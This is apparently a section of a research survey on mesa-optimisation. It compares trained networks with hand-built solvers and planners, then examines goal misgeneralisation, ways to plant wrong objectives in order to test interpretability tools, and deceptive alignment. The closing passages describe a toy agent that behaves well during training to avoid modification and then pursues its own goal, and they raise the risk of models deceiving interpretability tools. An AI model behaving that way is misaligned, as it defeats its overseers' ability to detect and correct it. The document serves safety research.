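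In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to find the path from the root of a tree to a goal. After training on 150,000 trees, each given as a shuffled list of connections, the network was right on 99.7% of 15,000 new ones. Their analysis, which included causal tests, indicates that the network uses *backward chaining*. It first collects the two ends of each connection in one place, then climbs from the goal towards the root.

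Suppose the root A has the children B and C, and B has the children D and E. Working forward from A to reach E, the network must first choose between B and C. Backward chaining starts from E and needs no search, because E's only parent is B and B's only parent is A. The match with a known algorithm is closer here than in Sokoban, but the algorithm barely qualifies as an optimiser, since it never compares alternatives.

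Depth limits this network much as it limits the grid search. With $L$ layers, a single climb reaches goals up to $L-1$ edges away. For more distant goals, the transformer also climbs from other nodes in parallel and joins the pieces, and when that is not enough it relies on heuristics. Attention can look up any token, so in principle a transformer could go much further with the same number of layers. If each node first stores its parent, one lookup gives its grandparent, the next gives the ancestor four edges up, and each further lookup doubles the distance. The $L-1$ limit on a single climb therefore comes from the learned algorithm rather than the architecture.

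Transformers can also get past the limit by writing out intermediate steps. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies the same task in shallow transformers that record each step as text. To produce the path from root to goal, such a network has to first trace it backwards from the goal, recognise the root, and then reverse what it has written. Researchers can read the intermediate path in the output without a probe.

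General graphs are a harder test than trees because a node can have several predecessors, so walking back from the goal involves choices. Of these studies, only Saldyt and Kambhampati's compared a trained network with a compiled one running the same search, and their internal computations matched poorly even when the answers were right.

The baseline algorithm is least specific for chess. In *Evidence of learned look-ahead in a chess-playing neural network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) found evidence that Leela Chess Zero looks a few moves ahead. Bush and colleagues point out that the study did not investigate whether the network can plan more generally. Many search algorithms look ahead, so evidence of look-ahead cannot single out one of them. A network could also have a plan without searching, if it represented the next few moves of one promising line but did not compare that line with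 another.

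## Optimisers built into the architecture

In the constructions described so far, researchers set the weights of an ordinary architecture by hand. Designers can also hard-code an optimiser by making a solver one of the network's components. Training then sets the remaining weights, which determine what problem the solver receives and how the network uses the solution.

### Layers that solve a problem

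Amos and Kolter (2017) introduced a layer of this kind in *OptNet*. Its output is the solution of a quadratic program, which means the vector $z$ that minimises a quadratic function under linear constraints:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z\ \tfrac12 z^{\top}Qz + p^{\top}z \quad\text{subject to}\quad Az=b,\; Gz\le h.$$

The constants $Q$, $p$, $A$, $b$, $G$ and $h$ can be trained weights or outputs of earlier layers. Training them requires computing how the solution changes when each constant changes slightly. The solution satisfies a known set of equations, and differentiating those equations gives this gradient without retracing the solver's steps. For example, a layer that has to bring $z$ as close as possible to 5 without exceeding a limit of 3 outputs 3. Changing the 5 slightly has no effect, while raising the limit slightly raises the output by the same amount, so only the limit receives a gradient.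 Amos and Kolter's network learned to solve 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles from examples, without being given the rules.

*Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers* (Agrawal et al., 2019) extended the idea to a much wider class of convex problems, in which every local minimum is also global. A designer writes the problem in a modelling language, and the software computes the gradients.

Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016) built a planner into a network in *Value Iteration Networks*. Value iteration repeatedly updates an estimate of how good each situation $s$ is:

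$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big],$$

where $R$ is the reward for action $a$, $P$ gives the probabilities of the next situation, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. On a grid, a convolution can compute the bracket for every square and action, and a maximum over actions completes the update. The designers fix the maximum and the number of repetitions, while training sets the reward map and the kernels that stand for moves.

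The 3-by-3 maze with a wall in the centre shows the resemblance to the hand-built wave. With a reward of −1 for every move, a fixed value of 0 at the goal and no discounting, the start has a value of −4 after four updates, which is minus its distance from the goal. The agent then moves to whichever neighbour has the highest value. Training might produce these rewards, or it might produce others that lead to the same moves.

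### Least squares at every token

The *mesa-layer* applies the same approach to attention. Von Oswald and colleagues designed it because their constructions need many layers of linear attention to come close to a least-squares solution. At every token $t$, the mesa-layer finds the matrix that best maps the keys so far to their values:

$$\hat\Phi_t=\arg\min_\Phi\ \tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{t}\lVert v_i-\Phi k_i\rVert^2+\tfrac{1}{2\lambda}\lVert\Phi\rVert^2 .$$

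It then applies $\hat\Phi_t$ to the current query. This is ridge regression with a penalty $1/\lambda$ that each attention head learns. When the penalty is very strong, the output becomes proportional to that of linear attention.

Solving the problem afresh at each token would be wasteful, because only one key and one value are new. The layer instead keeps the inverse matrix $R_t$ from the ridge formula and updates it:

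$$R_t=R_{t-1}-\frac{R_{t-1}k_tk_t^{\top}R_{t-1}}{1+k_t^{\top}R_{t-1}k_t},\qquad R_0=\lambda I .$$

The solution is $\hat\Phi_t=\big(\sum_i v_ik_i^{\top}\big)R_t$. One can also write it as a correction to the previous solution:

$$\hat\Phi_t=\hat\Phi_{t-1}+(v_t-\hat\Phi_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}R_t .$$

This differs from the delta rule only in that the matrix $R_t$ replaces the learning rate $\beta$. With the three examples from the gradient descent construction and $\lambda=1$, the layer computes:

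| Key | Value | Error before the update | $\hat\Phi$ after the update | Prediction for (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | (1, 0) | 2 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | −1 | (1, −0.5) | 1.5 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | (1.125, −0.375) | 1.875 |

The last row is the ridge regression answer. If the last two examples are swapped, the mesa-layer still predicts 1.875. The delta rule with $\beta=1$ predicts 3 in the original order but 1 after the swap, because each correction can introduce errors into what the rule stored earlier.

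### Does an exact solver help?

Von Oswald and colleagues also proposed the mesa-layer, which solves a least-squares problem exactly, as a test of whether trained transformers approximate least squares over several layers. If they do, using the layer should improve them.

On sequences generated by a random matrix, a single mesa-layer had a lower error than six layers of linear attention. A two-layer network, with softmax attention followed by a mesa-layer, did better than every other model tested, including transformers with seven softmax layers. Networks made only of mesa-layers, without a softmax layer to join neighbouring vectors, generally did worse.

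They then trained small language models on the Pile, a large collection of English text and code. The first layer was always softmax attention, and the later layers were softmax attention, linear attention or mesa-layers. Models with mesa-layers beat those with linear attention in every configuration. They roughly matched models that used only softmax attention when both had two layers, but not when both had four. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledged that these results cannot establish whether ordinary transformers contain mesa-optimisers, but took the strong performance of mesa-layers as a hint that ordinary transformers might.

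An improvement from adding an exact least-squares solver is only weak evidence that the original network was approximating least squares. The solver could also help a network that had been doing something else and had lacked a good solver. A large improvement fits this second explanation at least as well, because a network that already solved the problem accurately would have little to gain. Training also adapts every other layer to the solver, so the two networks may distribute computation across their layers differently.

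A closer test would keep the trained network and replace one softmax layer with an exact least-squares solver that receives the same keys, values and queries. If the layer had been solving that problem, the network's outputs should hardly change. Von Oswald and colleagues made a similar replacement with linear attention, but trained the new layer to imitate the old one.

### MesaNet

The original mesa-layer was impractical for larger models. It had to process tokens one at a time during training, which made it about ten times slower at 400 million parameters. It also became unstable with a *forget gate*, a factor below 1 that reduces the influence of older tokens. Without forget gates, its perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, was about 23% higher on a large text dataset.

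Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, solved both problems. *MesaNet* appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. Its layer stores two running sums,

$$G_t=\gamma_tG_{t-1}+\beta_tv_tk_t^{\top},\qquad H_t=\gamma_tH_{t-1}+\beta_tk_tk_t^{\top},$$

where $\gamma_t$ is the forget gate and $\beta_t$ controls how strongly the new token counts. The output is $G_t(H_t+\Lambda)^{-1}q_t$, with a learned penalty $\Lambda$. The layer does not compute the inverse. It finds $(H_t+\Lambda)^{-1}q_t$ by the conjugate gradient method, an iterative solver that chooses each step so that it does not undo the progress of earlier ones. The main work in each step has the same form as linear attention, so existing software can process many tokens at once.

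The researchers trained models with about 140 million, 440 million and 940 million parameters on up to 50 billion tokens. The baselines were a transformer and several recurrent networks, which store the past in a memory of fixed size. All shared the same overall design, data and nearly the same number of parameters, and the researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each. The largest models gave these results:

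| Model | Average perplexity | Reasoning over longer context | Recall from the context | Unscrambling words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MesaNet | 13.79 | 45.0% | 41.8% | 10.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 13.87 | 44.8% | 39.5% | 8.9% |
| DeltaNet (delta rule) | 14.05 | 43.9% | 40.5% | 7.9% |
| Mamba2 | 14.58 | 41.6% | 37.7% | 4.2% |
| Transformer | 13.79 | 45.5% | 52.3% | 7.0% |

The gain over the best recurrent baseline was small but consistent across these measures. *MesaNet* claims a lower validation perplexity than the transformer at all three sizes, but in its own figures for the smallest models, the transformer has the lower perplexity, at 15.81 compared with 16.05 for MesaNet.

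The largest models had equal averages but different strengths. MesaNet predicted better for more than 500 tokens from the start of a text, and the transformer predicted better after that. The transformer was also far better at recalling facts from the context. It keeps every earlier token, whereas MesaNet has to compress them into two matrices per head before a later question appears. If softmax attention only approximated the mesa-layer's regression, the exact version should not have scored ten percentage points lower. Attention in language models must therefore do something else, either in addition to this regression or instead of it.

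With $k$ solver steps, a MesaNet layer needs roughly $k$ times as much arithmetic as linear attention. Training used 30 steps, but stopping once the answer was accurate enough reduced the average to about nine without a loss in performance. In most layers, the problems in one or two heads became harder to solve as the text grew, while the other heads needed few steps throughout. Generation was still about as fast as with Gated DeltaNet, because moving data in memory takes more time than the arithmetic.

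### Hard-coding optimisation for safety

Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019 that hard-coded optimisation might make learned optimisers less likely. Training would only have to supply an objective, and a network with a strong built-in optimiser would gain less from learning its own. For this to work, built-in optimisation must be competitive enough that developers will use it, people must be able to read the objective, and the built-in optimiser must remove the pressure to learn another. Supporters see the proposal as one safety measure among several, since a built-in optimiser cannot rule out a learned one.

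Networks with built-in optimisers have had mixed results against other networks. Thayaparan and colleagues (2021) added a convex solver to the language model BERT for a reasoning task. Their system, with a 110-million-parameter BERT, slightly outperformed a plain BERT with 340 million. MesaNet competes with transformers on average perplexity, but only at modest sizes, and the gap in recall remains. Test-time training layers adjust some of their own weights while processing an input. In *Test-Time Training Done Right*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) report that many earlier versions used GPUs very inefficiently. Their own version scales to video models with 14 billion parameters. In Sokoban, however, the DRC, which had to learn its own planner, solved more levels than the networks modelled on planning algorithms.

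Success with built-in solvers would have the drawback of strengthening the original argument for expecting mesa-optimisers. If solvers improve performance when people build them in, an ordinary network would also benefit from learning one.

The objective is easier to read when its parts have a clear meaning. In *Gnu-RL*, a controller for a building's heating and cooling (Chen, Cai and Bergés, 2019), the learned numbers describe how the building responds, so an engineer can compare them with measurements. Researchers can plot the reward map of a value iteration network, but training depends only on the resulting moves. In the maze with red doors, the map could assign reward to red squares instead of doors. The built-in planner doesn't prevent this error, although researchers might spot it in the map before the agent moves.

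The mesa-layer's objective is harder to interpret. Its formula is always squared error plus a penalty, but earlier layers produce the keys and values that define each problem. Von Oswald and colleagues note that training discovers these objectives, though not the optimiser. Their largest model has 28 layers with 12 heads each, so it solves about 690,000 regression problems for a text of 2,048 tokens. A researcher can print any of these problems. Solving one means finding a map between lists of 128 numbers, and a researcher who knows that the map has a small error learns little about the whole model's goal, if it has one.

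Training can make the solver nearly irrelevant without changing the formula for its objective. In one of the 2023 experiments, every sequence followed the same matrix $W$, so a network could store $W$ in its weights. Von Oswald and colleagues found no evidence of their proposed mesa-optimisers there. Even near the start of a sequence, a single mesa-layer predicted better than regression on that sequence would allow. It could have done this by using each vector $s_i$ as a key and $Ws_i$ as the value, with a weak penalty. The regression would then return the answer that the value matrix had already computed.

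The third premise, that a built-in optimiser removes the pressure to learn another, has the least support. It does not follow from Hubinger and colleagues' own toy model, in which each situation receives $(P-f(x))/N+x$ bits of optimisation. If designers add $c$ bits of built-in search, the total rises by $c$, but each further bit of learned search still subtracts $f'(x)/N$ bits from the total and adds one. The pressure falls only if the built-in search does work that learned search would otherwise have done.

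A least-squares solver can do a network's regression, but it cannot find the order in which to push boxes. A network with mesa-layers can still learn a search algorithm, because it also has feed-forward blocks and its layers can pass intermediate results to one another. The MesaNet experiments measured performance and how much compute the network used, but did not test whether the rest of the network contained fewer learned optimisers.

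Researchers could test this directly in Sokoban by training copies of the DRC with and without a built-in route planner, then looking for path channels and plan extension kernels in the learned layers. If the premise is right, these channels and kernels should be weaker or absent in the copies with the planner, and erasing them should hurt performance less. If they were just as strong, the copies with the built-in planner would have learned a second one.

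## What the comparisons show about misaligned inner objectives

The safety concern about learned optimisers rests on an argument with four steps:

1. Training produces a network that runs an optimiser of its own.
2. The optimiser's mesa-objective differs from the base objective, although both lead to equally good behaviour in training.
3. In a new situation, the optimiser still works well.
4. The network therefore pursues the mesa-objective competently where doing so scores badly on the base objective.

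How much harm a misaligned inner objective causes depends on what the network can affect. Hubinger and colleagues were most concerned about optimisers whose objectives and procedures generalise to the real world, and they were certain that no system in 2019 contained a dangerous optimiser.

Comparing a trained network with a hand-built optimisation algorithm directly tests whether the network has learned an optimiser. It also helps show whether the learned optimiser's objective (the mesa-objective) differs from the objective used in training (the base objective), because the hand-built algorithm's objective is part of its formula. If the network matches the hand-built algorithm, researchers can compare the two objectives and look for inputs on which they disagree.

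Behaviour in training may not reveal that an agent's objective differs from the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an environment in which pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. The base objective rewards light. An agent that maximises button presses and one that maximises light both press the button as often as they can. The delay before the reward shows that the reward comes from the lamp, but training selects agents by their behaviour, which is the same for both. Comparing the agents with two hand-built planners, one that scores presses and one that scores light, could distinguish them.

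Out-of-distribution tests bear on the third step, and for regression the argument often fails there. A transformer that fails on larger targets, like the one Liu and colleagues tested, is not competently pursuing a different objective. The fourth step follows only if the objectives disagree on inputs where the optimiser still works.

### Two objectives in one regression problem

Even a perfect regression solver minimises the error on the examples, while training penalises the error on the test input. The same $w$ minimises both errors when the labels are clean and there are enough examples, but a single wrong label can make the best $w$ for one differ from the best $w$ for the other.

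The true weight vector in the usual three examples is $(2,-1)$. If we corrupt the label of $(1,1)$ from 1 to 4, the true answer for the test input $(2,1)$ is still 3.

| Solver | $w$ | Total squared error on the examples | Prediction | Distance from the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | (2, 1) | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Two gradient steps | (7/3, 2/3) | 3.89 | 5.33 | 2.33 |
| Least squares | (3, 0) | 3 | 6 | 3 |
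| Ridge regression, penalty 1 | (1.875, 0.375) | 4.97 | 4.125 | 1.125 |
| True weights | (2, −1) | 9 | 3 | 0 |

After the first gradient step, further optimisation reduces the error on the examples but moves the prediction away from the truth. The true weights fit the corrupted examples worse than any solver's answer does. Ridge regression fits the examples about as well as a single gradient step, but its prediction is much closer to the truth.

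Better inner optimisation can increase or reduce the error on a corrupted prompt, depending on the corruption. If the correct answer is 3 and the corruption changes the label by $c$, one gradient step predicts $2+c$ and least squares predicts $3+c$. Least squares is further from the truth whenever $c$ is above one half, but the gradient step is further if the corruption lowers the label to −2. If errors in both directions are equally likely, the average squared error is $c^2$ for least squares and $c^2+1$ for the gradient step. The base objective is an average over many prompts, so a single bad prompt does not show that training produced the wrong solver.

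Suppose most corrupted labels in training are too high. A network that takes one optimisation step could then score better than a network that solves least squares exactly, because it stops before fully fitting the errors. Hubinger and colleagues use the term *suboptimality alignment* for cases where a misaligned optimiser does well in training because of a flaw in its optimisation. Their example is a cleaning robot whose objective is to minimise the amount of stuff in existence. It cleans well as long as it mistakenly believes that cleaning destroys the dirt, and stops once it learns otherwise. In the regression network, running the layer more times would remove the flaw and make the predictions worse.

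The cause of this failure can fairly be described as ordinary overfitting. Any learner that relies on its data will go wrong when the data are wrong, and the solver has no goal that conflicts with anyone's. The example still meets the formal definition of a gap between a mesa-objective and a base objective, so the definition covers many harmless cases, and finding such a gap is not enough to show danger.

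### Short routes without a price on length

Sokoban is a less trivial case because the network there chooses actions. The training reward was +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, +10 for solving the level and −0.1 for every move. The path channels do not represent the penalty for moves, but the network still usually takes short routes. Taufeeque and colleagues say this is because the shortest route tends to connect the box to the target first.

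To separate length from speed, Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with one route of 7 squares and another of 13. They set the network's internal state by hand so that each route lacked only its last two squares. Both routes reached the target, but the longer one arrived with a stronger signal, and the network chose it. When the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter one lacked two, the network chose the shorter one. They concluded that in this case the network's "true value" is to pick the valid plan closest to completion, rather than the shorter plan.

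The comparison with hand-built search weakens the conclusion that the network's objective ignores length. Breadth-first search does not penalise length either, and it finds the shortest route only because it reaches the goal along that route first. If a researcher marked most of a long route by hand, breadth-first search would also finish that route first, but few people would infer from this that its objective ignores length. The experiment shows that the preference for short routes comes from the timing of the search, not that the preference is absent.

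The two readings make different predictions about unmodified levels. If the network has the same objective as the training reward and implements it through timing, it should pick the shorter route whenever the search starts from scratch. But its kernels extend straight routes more strongly than turns, so it might choose a long straight route over a shorter one with many bends, which breadth-first search would never do. Testing it on levels that offer both kinds of route would show how far its rule departs from the reward. Another test would add a penalty for crossing some squares. The timing of an ordinary wave does not reflect such a penalty, although further training might teach the network to spread more slowly across those squares.

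Until someone runs these tests, "first to connect" is best described as a proxy for the reward that works well on ordinary levels. Hubinger and colleagues give a reason to expect such proxies. Training can reduce the computation a network does at run time by selecting an objective that is easy to compute and usually leads to the same result. In their example from evolution, a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Disliking pain takes much less computation. By the same reasoning, a penalty on computing time may make learned optimisers less likely but also make any that arise more likely to pursue a proxy.

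Taufeeque and colleagues call the difference in Sokoban benign, and the rewards are consistent with that. Six extra moves reduce the reward by 0.6, while solving a level with four boxes earns 14 before the penalty for moves. The difference is more worrying for attempts to read objectives from a network's internals, because someone who looked only at the strengths in the path channels would miss the preference for short routes. The network has a separate output that estimates future reward, and Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that this output accounts for length by counting active squares in the path channels. An auditor could therefore find two different "value functions" in one network.

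### Does it matter whether the network searches?

One objection to the programme is that it does not matter whether a system uses search. If a capable system pursues the wrong goal in a new situation, the result is equally bad whether it compared plans or followed well-tuned reactions. On this view, researchers should study *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for a goal its designers did not intend.

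Experiments have shown that trained agents can learn misaligned objectives. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on simple video games and then changed one feature. In CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When it was placed elsewhere, the agents still avoided obstacles and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin. In another game, agents were rewarded only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. They trained with twice as many chests as keys. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to collect every key, although half were useless.

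Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation without referring to search. Under their definition, a policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and Orseau and colleagues' method rates it as more likely to be an agent than a device. In a small grid world, the method assigned a 0.9999 probability of being an agent to a policy that always went to the goal's old location, and 0.07 to a policy that had memorised one path and moved at random elsewhere. A set of reflexes that always led to the old location would score as high as a planner.

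*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning. Its definition requires that the system could have achieved the intended goal in the new situation, but not that it has an internal representation of a goal or a "desire" to pursue it. In one example, the researchers gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as $x+y-3$, each with two unknown values that the model had to ask for. When an expression had no unknowns, such as $6+2$, the model still asked a question, "What's 6?". Its behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question before answering, which it had picked up from the prompt alone.

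Langosco and colleagues agree that goal misgeneralisation can occur without mesa-optimisation, and they don't claim to have shown any mesa-optimisers. But they give two reasons why mesa-optimisation could matter in its own right. First, an optimiser with the right objective may pursue it by undesirable means, as when a system trained to predict events might make its predictions come true. Second, an optimiser may behave badly on familiar inputs, for instance by deceiving people, whereas they define goal misgeneralisation as a failure on unfamiliar ones.

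Search also affects how a wrong goal carries over to new situations. Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-optimiser to follow its objective more reliably than other systems after a change of environment, because it computes each action from the objective. For example, a planner with the wrong goal can still find a route to it in a new kind of maze, where reflexes tuned to old mazes may fail. However, they admit that it is unclear whether search is necessary or even sufficient for coherent objectives. The CoinRun agents pursued the wrong goal competently, though nobody has shown that they search.

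The most practical reason to study internals is that the same behaviour can fit many goals. The CoinRun agents might have learned to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues separated these goals by building levels in which the agent could walk through the wall. In all 114 cases, it walked through and kept going right. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave the highest values to positions just before the wall, and its values hardly changed when a coin was visible. Reading the critic would have suggested "reach the wall", which is neither the intended goal nor the one the agent followed. As in Sokoban, something that looks like a value function need not determine the action, and only an intervention or a well-chosen new environment can show whether it does.

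Comparing trained agents with hand-coded ones would be useful even if the objection is correct. In the game with keys and chests, researchers could write one policy to collect keys as efficiently as possible and another to open chests as efficiently as possible. If the trained agent's choices matched the first policy across many mazes, that would be strong evidence that it had learned the wrong goal, whether or not it uses search.

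### Regression and agency

Taufeeque and colleagues remark that in-context regression "doesn't constitute agentic behavior", which suggests a different objection, specific to regression. The regression solver searches over weight vectors and outputs a number. Its objective does not refer to anything outside the prompt, and the optimisation starts again with each new prompt. A more powerful solver would make predictions closer to the least-squares answer, but the added power would not make it behave as an agent.

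No result about regression shows that a learned optimiser would acquire goals about the world, or that it would pursue them competently in new surroundings. Those are later steps in the argument for misaligned inner objectives. The first step, that a learned system might itself perform optimisation, does not depend on agency. Hubinger and colleagues note that this could in principle happen in any sufficiently expressive learned system, and regression is where researchers have most precisely tested whether it does. The regression studies also show how easily researchers can mistake one algorithm for another when testing, which is a risk in studies of agents too.

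Sokoban is closer to the original worry about misaligned inner objectives, but still far from it, because its world is a small board and a wrong objective can at worst leave a puzzle unsolved. In their slides, Taufeeque and colleagues state the more general aim of reliably telling whether a network is an optimiser and what its true goal is. Progress on identifying a network's true goal would require networks whose true goals researchers already know.

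### Planting a wrong objective

Researchers could hand-build networks that contain optimisers with known wrong objectives and check whether interpretability tools can recover those objectives. They could then try the same tools on networks trained to have such objectives.

A suitable wrong objective has to be invisible in ordinary use. Weighted least squares has this property. Instead of the usual loss, the network minimises

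$$L_a(w)=\sum_i a_i\,(w\cdot x_i-y_i)^2,$$

where the positive weights $a_i$ make some examples count more than others. With clean labels and enough examples, every choice of weights leads to the same $w$. The weights matter only when the labels conflict. In the three-example prompt, let the third example have weight $a$ and the others weight 1:

| Weight of the third example | Prediction with the clean label, 1 | Prediction with the corrupted label, 4 |
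|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 3.75 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 3 | 7.29 |

The change to the gradient descent construction is small. Each token holds a second copy of its input, multiplied by $a_i$. The keys read this copy, while the queries read the original input. A feed-forward block before the first layer could make the copy and multiply it by ten whenever the example has a certain mark. With enough layers and a suitable learning rate, the network gives correct answers on clean prompts but favours the marked examples on conflicting ones.

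The hand-built wave allows a similar change for planning. Suppose the wave starts from the goal, which the network finds by reading a map of doors. If the network reads a map of red things instead, it behaves identically in every maze where the doors are red and nothing else is. The planted objective then depends on which map the first layer reads, so a tool that examines weights could find it without a test on a maze with a blue door.

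The researchers who build the networks should not operate the tools. The operators would have to name the objective and predict the network's answers on conflicting prompts or in mazes with blue doors, because a vague description can seem right after the fact. Some of the networks should have the correct objective, so that a tool cannot succeed by always reporting a problem.

Success on hand-built networks alone would be weak evidence that a tool works, because their sparse weights are easy to read. In the second stage, researchers would train ordinary networks on conflicting prompts, using the weighted objective's answers as targets. They would not yet know what the network had learned, because another rule could give the same answers on the training prompts. They would have to confirm the objective with new prompts and interventions before testing any tool. The training method behind InterpBench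 could make this easier.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did something like this second stage on a much larger scale. They deliberately trained a language model to have a hidden objective and tested whether auditors could discover it. Their model is far closer than a regression network to the systems people worry about. But a hand-built network has an advantage over any trained model, because researchers know its exact mechanism. If a tool fails on a hand-built network, the tool must be poor, whereas a failure on a language model may also mean that the model doesn't represent the objective in the way researchers assumed.

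The last stage would use networks that learned wrong goals by accident, such as the CoinRun agents that run past coins. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this problem, so researchers could vary that percentage to produce a series of agents with weaker and weaker versions of the wrong goal. A good tool should correctly rank the agents by the strength of that goal before anyone tests them on new levels.

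### What a construction leaves out

A hand-built algorithm can show what a wrong objective looks like, but not how often training produces one. Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples of goal misgeneralisation deliberately, so those examples also provide little evidence of how likely the problem is in practice. A learned objective is also likely to be messier than a hand-built one. The preference for short routes in Sokoban is spread across the timing of a whole search, and no single weight in the network contains it.

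Deceptive alignment is the hardest form of misalignment to model. Hubinger and colleagues list three conditions for it. The mesa-optimiser must have an objective that extends beyond its next weight update. It must be able to model the fact that training selects it for a particular base objective, and have some model of that objective. It must also expect the threat of modification to end eventually. The regression networks meet none of these conditions. Their objective covers a single prompt, and nothing in their activations is known to represent the training process.

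Hubinger and colleagues illustrate deceptive alignment with a small grid with corners A and B. The base objective is to reach A, while the mesa-objective is to reach B as often as possible over five episodes. The first two episodes are training, and an agent that goes to B in either of them is modified to go to A from then on. Such an agent reaches B only once, so an agent that goes to A twice and then to B three times does better by its own objective.

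A researcher could easily write this behaviour into a network. There are only 32 sequences of five choices between A and B, and a planner that knew the rules could score them all and pick A, A, B, B, B. But the researcher would have to supply the long-term objective, the rule for modification and the fact that this rule stops applying after two episodes. It is an open question whether training would ever produce all three together. Hubinger and colleagues think a long-term objective is most plausible when the task itself requires planning across episodes. They also suggest that a system could learn about its own training from its input. For example, a program that forecasts technology shares might read about current AI methods.

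The planted version could still reveal a weakness in the tools. Suppose a researcher replaces B in the planner's objective with another corner, C. The agent still goes to A during the two training episodes, because avoiding modification serves either goal. If the researcher tested the intervention only on those episodes, the representation of B would seem to have no effect on behaviour, although it determines everything the agent does afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues describe a corresponding problem in training, where a fully deceptive optimiser's objective hardly affects its outputs, so there is little pressure to correct it.

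Shah and colleagues likewise note that a deceptive system and one that does what its designers intended could behave identically throughout training. They suggest that interpretability tools could tell the two apart if the system's computations encode the knowledge that its actions are not what people intended. Developers could then penalise the deception, but this might produce a system that also deceives the interpretability tools. A hand-built optimiser cannot reproduce this last problem, because no training process ever pushed its weights towards hiding what they compute.
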